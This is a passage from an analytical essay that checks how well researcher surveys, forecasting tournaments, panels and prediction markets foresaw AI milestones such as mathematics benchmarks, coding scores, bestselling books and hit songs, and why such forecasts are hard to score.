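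The forecasts did well only if the probable cases count as met. Of the nine milestones counted as met in the first row, only poker, Atari, Python code and the history essay have strong evidence. The probable cases are translation, transcription, voice acting and the two tasks about recognising unfamiliar objects. A strict count would be four of 15, which would make the forecasts look much too optimistic. The lenient count seems more appropriate for the 2016 survey, which asked only about feasibility. The 2019 survey asked about public achievement, so its count of seven out of 12 is more doubtful.

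The same test gives a different result for the distant milestones. By mean probabilities, five of the 20 milestones from 2016 had dates after 2026: the hit song, the equations of a virtual world, the novel, the Putnam contest and the theorems. The forecast curves for these five implied that AI would have reached one or two of them by now. It has clearly reached the Putnam milestone. The theorems are probably feasible too, and so are the novel and the song, at least with human help. Four out of five would be well above expectation. Researchers were therefore about right on average about the near future, but much too cautious about the tasks they thought were decades away.

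These results amount to fewer independent tests than the number of milestones suggests. Language models account for the essay, the code, the translation and both mathematics milestones, so a forecaster who didn't foresee language models would have got all five wrong in the same direction. The LEGO and laundry milestones both depend on robot hands. We can learn a little from these results about how well researchers foresaw two or three technologies, but much less about how good they are at forecasting in general.

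More of the forecasts can be checked soon. On average, the 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance that by the beginning of 2027 a robot would be able to assemble an IKEA chair faster than a person. They expected the hacking contest milestone and a car that drives better than the median human before the end of 2027.

### Dates for tasks that AI had already done

Some respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done, which is a reason to doubt that they were well informed even about the present. AI Impacts asked about poker and simple Python code in its 2022 survey, although Pluribus had beaten poker professionals three years earlier and Codex had come out the year before. In the 2023 survey, the date for simple Python code moved earlier by more than most of the others. The new date couldn't be earlier than the 2023 survey itself, so the 2022 respondents must have put the milestone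 well into the future, probably in late 2024 or later.

Grace and colleagues accepted this problem to keep the surveys comparable. Zhang and colleagues instead dropped poker in 2019. That spared respondents a pointless forecast, but asking about a task AI has already completed is also a useful check on how much people know.

The questionnaire may be part of the problem, because it has no option for "already done". In the fixed-years framing, someone who knows that AI has done a task will answer 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years, and so will someone who is certain that it will take eight more years. Both sets of answers produce the same fitted curve, which may put the 50% point several years away.

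But this can't be the whole explanation. People in the fixed-probabilities half can answer zero years. If they all did, half of the curves would start at 100%, and the combined forecast would reach 50% immediately. A combined date two years away means that many of them also thought the task was unfinished.

They could have had good reasons. A milestone's full wording is often stricter than its short name, so people can disagree about whether a result meets it. A careful reader might doubt that beating professionals over 10,000 hands amounts to winning the World Series of Poker, or that Codex had worked out Quicksort for itself.

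Ordinary ignorance probably matters as well. Researchers can't follow all of a field this large, and because tasks are assigned randomly, a specialist in medical imaging may have to predict when AI will master poker.

Some forecasts were also too early. In 2019, at least one respondent gave AI a 90% chance of folding laundry like a shop employee within zero years, and at least one gave the same answer for winning at Angry Birds. Seven years later, AI doesn't appear to have done either. A few answers like these have little effect on the combined date, but they suggest that some people answered very quickly or had a much easier task in mind.

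This confusion could account for much of the forecast for a task expected within a few years, because a two-year wait may mostly reflect respondents who didn't know AI had already done it. It matters far less for the Putnam contest or the theorems, which AI was nowhere near achieving in 2016. AI Impacts could easily measure the problem by asking respondents first whether AI has already done each task, and then for a date. It could then report the forecasts of those who knew the current state of the art separately.

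## How other forecasters did on dated AI milestones

The researchers may have been wrong about mathematics and robots partly because they had no special skill in forecasting and the surveys didn't reward them for being right. Other groups have forecast AI progress with rewards for accuracy, more precise questions or more time to think. They too underestimated progress in mathematics when they looked several years ahead. They did better when they forecast test scores a year ahead. Few of their questions about novels and songs have an outcome yet.

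### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest that ran from June 2022 until forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in fields such as AI and climate. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

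By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
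| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Its closest equivalent in the researcher surveys is the Putnam contest. The 2019 respondents expected AI to master the Putnam in 2032, and it did so in late 2025. The tournament's participants had seen three more years of progress than those respondents and debated their answers, but they still thought an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 very unlikely.

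The other three results reflect less badly on the forecasters. An outcome that experts gave a 43.5% chance isn't very surprising. All four forecasts were too cautious, but similar language models produced all four results, so the forecasting mistakes are not fully independent.

The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts in every row, which suggests that knowing the field helped more than general forecasting skill. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

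Participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million and 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the machines captured 0.01 million. This resembles the researchers' over-optimism about robots, but two climate technologies are not much evidence for a general rule.

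Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the formula that continues the trend.

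### Forecasts for a single year

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey with a much shorter horizon. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through social media or the newsletter of AI Digest, a website that explains AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results and describes the respondents as fairly junior. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than researchers' forecast of 2047 in the 2023 ESPAI.

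The last column below compares the rise they expected with the rise that happened. A figure of 100% would be a perfect forecast.

| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected rise as a share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
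| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | roughly 700% |

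The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored about 24%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher figures. Their median must have been at least 40%, because the median for everyone has to lie between the medians of the two groups. The overall figure was close partly because it combined forecasts that were far too low with others that were about right or too high.

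An out-of-date starting value explains some of the error on Cybench. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added to 45% the 27 points they added to 35%, they would have forecast 72%, halving the error. Epoch AI adds that some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

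Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where many expected scores to approach the maximum. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems kept scores down. But an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that got no credit for those problems could score at most 84%, so the forecast of 88% may have been too high because of faulty tests rather than because AI was worse than expected.

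Respondents made their largest errors on questions outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, only partly because the starting value was again outdated. Epoch AI puts the correct starting value, for the end of 2024, at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which even from that figure would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents also expected far more Americans to become worried about technology than did.

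People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A forecaster can predict next year's test scores correctly and still misjudge how much they matter. The 2019 survey was a little similar, in that people's views about HLMI had almost no connection with their dates for the milestones.

### A panel that keeps answering

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed its members about the future of AI in monthly rounds since June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the members as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

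ESPAI probably has too few researchers from frontier companies. LEAP gives some evidence on how much this matters, because 20 of its industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In LEAP's first three rounds, the different kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. A larger share of company staff in ESPAI might therefore have changed its dates less than one would expect, though 20 people are too few to be sure.

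Some of LEAP's forecasts already look too cautious. In those early rounds, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the benchmark, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The result came more than four years before the deadline, though it may not meet the exact terms of the LEAP question, which covers the whole benchmark.

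Forecasters in the spring 2026 round predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by the time it would take a skilled person, and the record was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The model that METR added on 8 May, 18 days after the round opened, reached 3.1 hours. That passed the public's year-end forecast and covered about 84% of the rise the experts expected.

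This time the superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts. They gave an even chance that the record would reach eight hours by 2028, while the experts gave an even chance by 2030. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the record was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would go from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in about six months. The trend may not continue, but both groups' forecasts implied a considerable slowdown.

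LEAP's main advantage is that it can survey the same people repeatedly. In the spring round, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 for the second time, nine months after the first. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

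### Novels and songs

LEAP hasn't published a date for an AI bestseller, but one of its scenarios for 2030 includes AI writing novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance. The scenario also has AI outcompeting every software engineer, finding cures for cancer and doing years of research in days or weeks, so an expert could think the novels quite likely and the whole scenario unlikely.

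Metaculus, a website where anyone can make and revise forecasts, has more direct questions. In December 2024, forecasters on *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times* (2020) collectively gave a 65% chance of this happening before 2030. The forecast was 52% in October 2025 and 60% that November, with 268 forecasters. On *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022), the median date in October 2025 was 25 October 2029, almost the same as ten months earlier.

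These dates are close to researchers' 2023 forecast of about 2030, although Metaculus applies a stricter test because the work must actually reach the list.

The steady date may not mean that people reconsidered and reached the same answer, since few new forecasters joined the question, which had 98 in December 2024 and 99 in October 2025. Forecasts on the two questions were also somewhat inconsistent at the end of 2024. A median date of October 2029 implies only slightly more than a 50% chance before 2030, but forecasters on the other question gave 65%. The wording differs a little, though probably not enough to explain the gap.

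In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 61.6% chance that an AI-created song would reach the *Billboard* Hot 100 before 2027. "Rubberz", which reached number 58 that summer, may count. According to Stereogum, a co-founder of Treblo said that someone appeared to have used the company's model to find the song's sound. Whoever judges the question would have to decide how much of a song AI must make for it to qualify. If "Rubberz" qualifies, the forecast was on the right side of 50%, though only 34 people had contributed to it.

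The forecast for a higher position also looks reasonable. In August, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20* put the chance at 26%, and by early December no AI song appeared to have reached the top 20. Their reasons concerned chart rules as well as music, and included YouTube's withdrawal of its data from *Billboard* and a report that *Billboard* had blocked an AI song.

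Questions about American charts would not count the largest AI hit, the Korean ballad that led the Melon chart. The song also won the television chart show *Inkigayo* on 29 November 2026, beating the boy band TXT, according to The Straits Times' *AI tops K-pop music chart. Fans aren't applauding*. Someone who forecast that AI would soon make a popular song would have been right, but might have scored badly on a question about the Hot 100.

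Manifold, where people bet with play money, has also had questions about books. *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI* concerned the *New York Times* list before the end of 2025. It resolved to no, though traders had at one time put the chance at 43%. A commenter on Manifold asked whether an AI-written book with a person's name on the spine would count. Terminator2 ruled such books out in *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book*, which has a deadline of the end of 2028. The chance there was 34% in April 2026, but only two people had traded. Authors have good reasons to hide their use of AI, so this question would probably miss the most likely kind of AI bestseller.

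### A bet on prize-winning books

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage bet that it would. One task is to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction, "with little or no human involvement". Others are to write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

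In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage set more precise terms than the survey milestones do. They limit human help and define "feasible" as achievable with about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. But a panel of judges has to decide what is good enough for a Pulitzer, and judges could disagree about that even more than about what is good enough to be a bestseller.

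Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. In an ordinary bet, he would need at least a 91% chance of winning to expect to break even. But each man has promised to donate his money whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charity. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%.

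The result may reveal little about novels. Brundage can win even if AI fails two tasks, so he could win without the books, and Marcus could win even if AI writes them. Results on the separate tasks would be more informative, and forecasts for them differ widely. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of success before 2030 at 99% on *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, which covers another of the ten tasks.

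### A date that moved later

Forecast dates for AI milestones sometimes move later. In the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the median date on Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI was around 2026. On 20 June 2026, it was 23 June 2028. Five weeks after that, it was two months later, 23 August 2028, so the expected wait had grown slightly.

The definition probably explains much of this. A single system must convince judges that it is human in a Turing test that follows the rules of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. It must also do well on a test of common sense and a school mathematics exam, and explore all of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. As with Angry Birds, the date depends on whether anyone tries to build such a system, test it and announce the result, and AI companies have little to gain from doing so.

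The forecast date also moves later as time passes without the system arriving, as happened with several survey milestones. In June, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 11 November 2026. If it has not arrived by then, that alone would move the median to about 2030.

General pessimism is a less likely explanation, because Metaculus' median date for a more demanding milestone, the "first general AI system", moved four months earlier during the same five weeks, from February 2033 to October 2032. Both shifts are small enough to be noise.

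### What makes a forecast easy to score

Benchmark questions have numerical answers, and the same test can be rerun every few months. Forecasters can therefore see a trend, and a forecast that simply extends it is hard to beat. An AI's first bestseller has no such trend, because the count stays at zero until the first one appears. A forecast of no change is therefore right every year except the one forecasters are trying to predict. This may be why traders could put the chance of an AI bestseller by 2025 at 43% with so little evidence for the figure.

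Forecasts over short horizons are easier to check and easier to get right. The AI Digest respondents looked one year ahead, the tournament's participants nearly three, and the 2016 researchers several decades, so a smaller error by the AI Digest respondents doesn't show that they were better forecasters. Metaculus forecasters can update after every new result, so their last forecast before an event will usually look good, even if their forecast two years earlier was badly wrong. A fair comparison would use forecasts made equally far ahead.

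Some of the results used to judge these forecasts are uncertain. In June 2026, the makers of FrontierMath released a corrected version after finding errors that affected 42% of its problems, so even the near-perfect forecast for 2025 was for a score on a partly faulty test. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological and other weapons. OpenAI replaced the rating scale in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they wouldn't be able to resolve the question. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, which forecasters had given a 30% chance.

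Cultural events are harder still to judge. CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) describes a bet on whether the rapper would perform in the half-time show. She danced and mouthed the words, but nobody could tell whether she was singing. Kalshi, a market where people bet real money, declined to name a winner and paid 26 cents to those who bet on yes and 74 cents to those who bet on no. Around 128 million people watched the event. AI's role in writing a novel may be even harder to judge, because far fewer people see how a novelist uses a chatbot.

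Betting can also change the outcome. Spotify removed streams of the song "Earrings" after the song jumped to the top of Spotify's American chart and the company found suspicious bets on Kalshi, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets*. A large market on whether an AI song will reach the Top 40 would give traders a reason to buy streams for one.

A correct forecast of a benchmark score can be of limited use. RE-Bench measures work on seven tidy machine-learning problems, and Epoch AI points out that real AI research involves far more code and less immediate feedback. A forecaster could predict the RE-Bench score exactly and learn little about whether AI can replace a researcher. A bestseller or a hit song is a messier measure, but it shows that AI has made something many people chose to buy or listen to.

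An annual blind test of whole novels by AI and human authors could have some of the advantages of both. Forecasters would have a number to predict, such as the share of readers who finished the AI books, and would soon have a trend to follow. The number would also measure something publishers care about.
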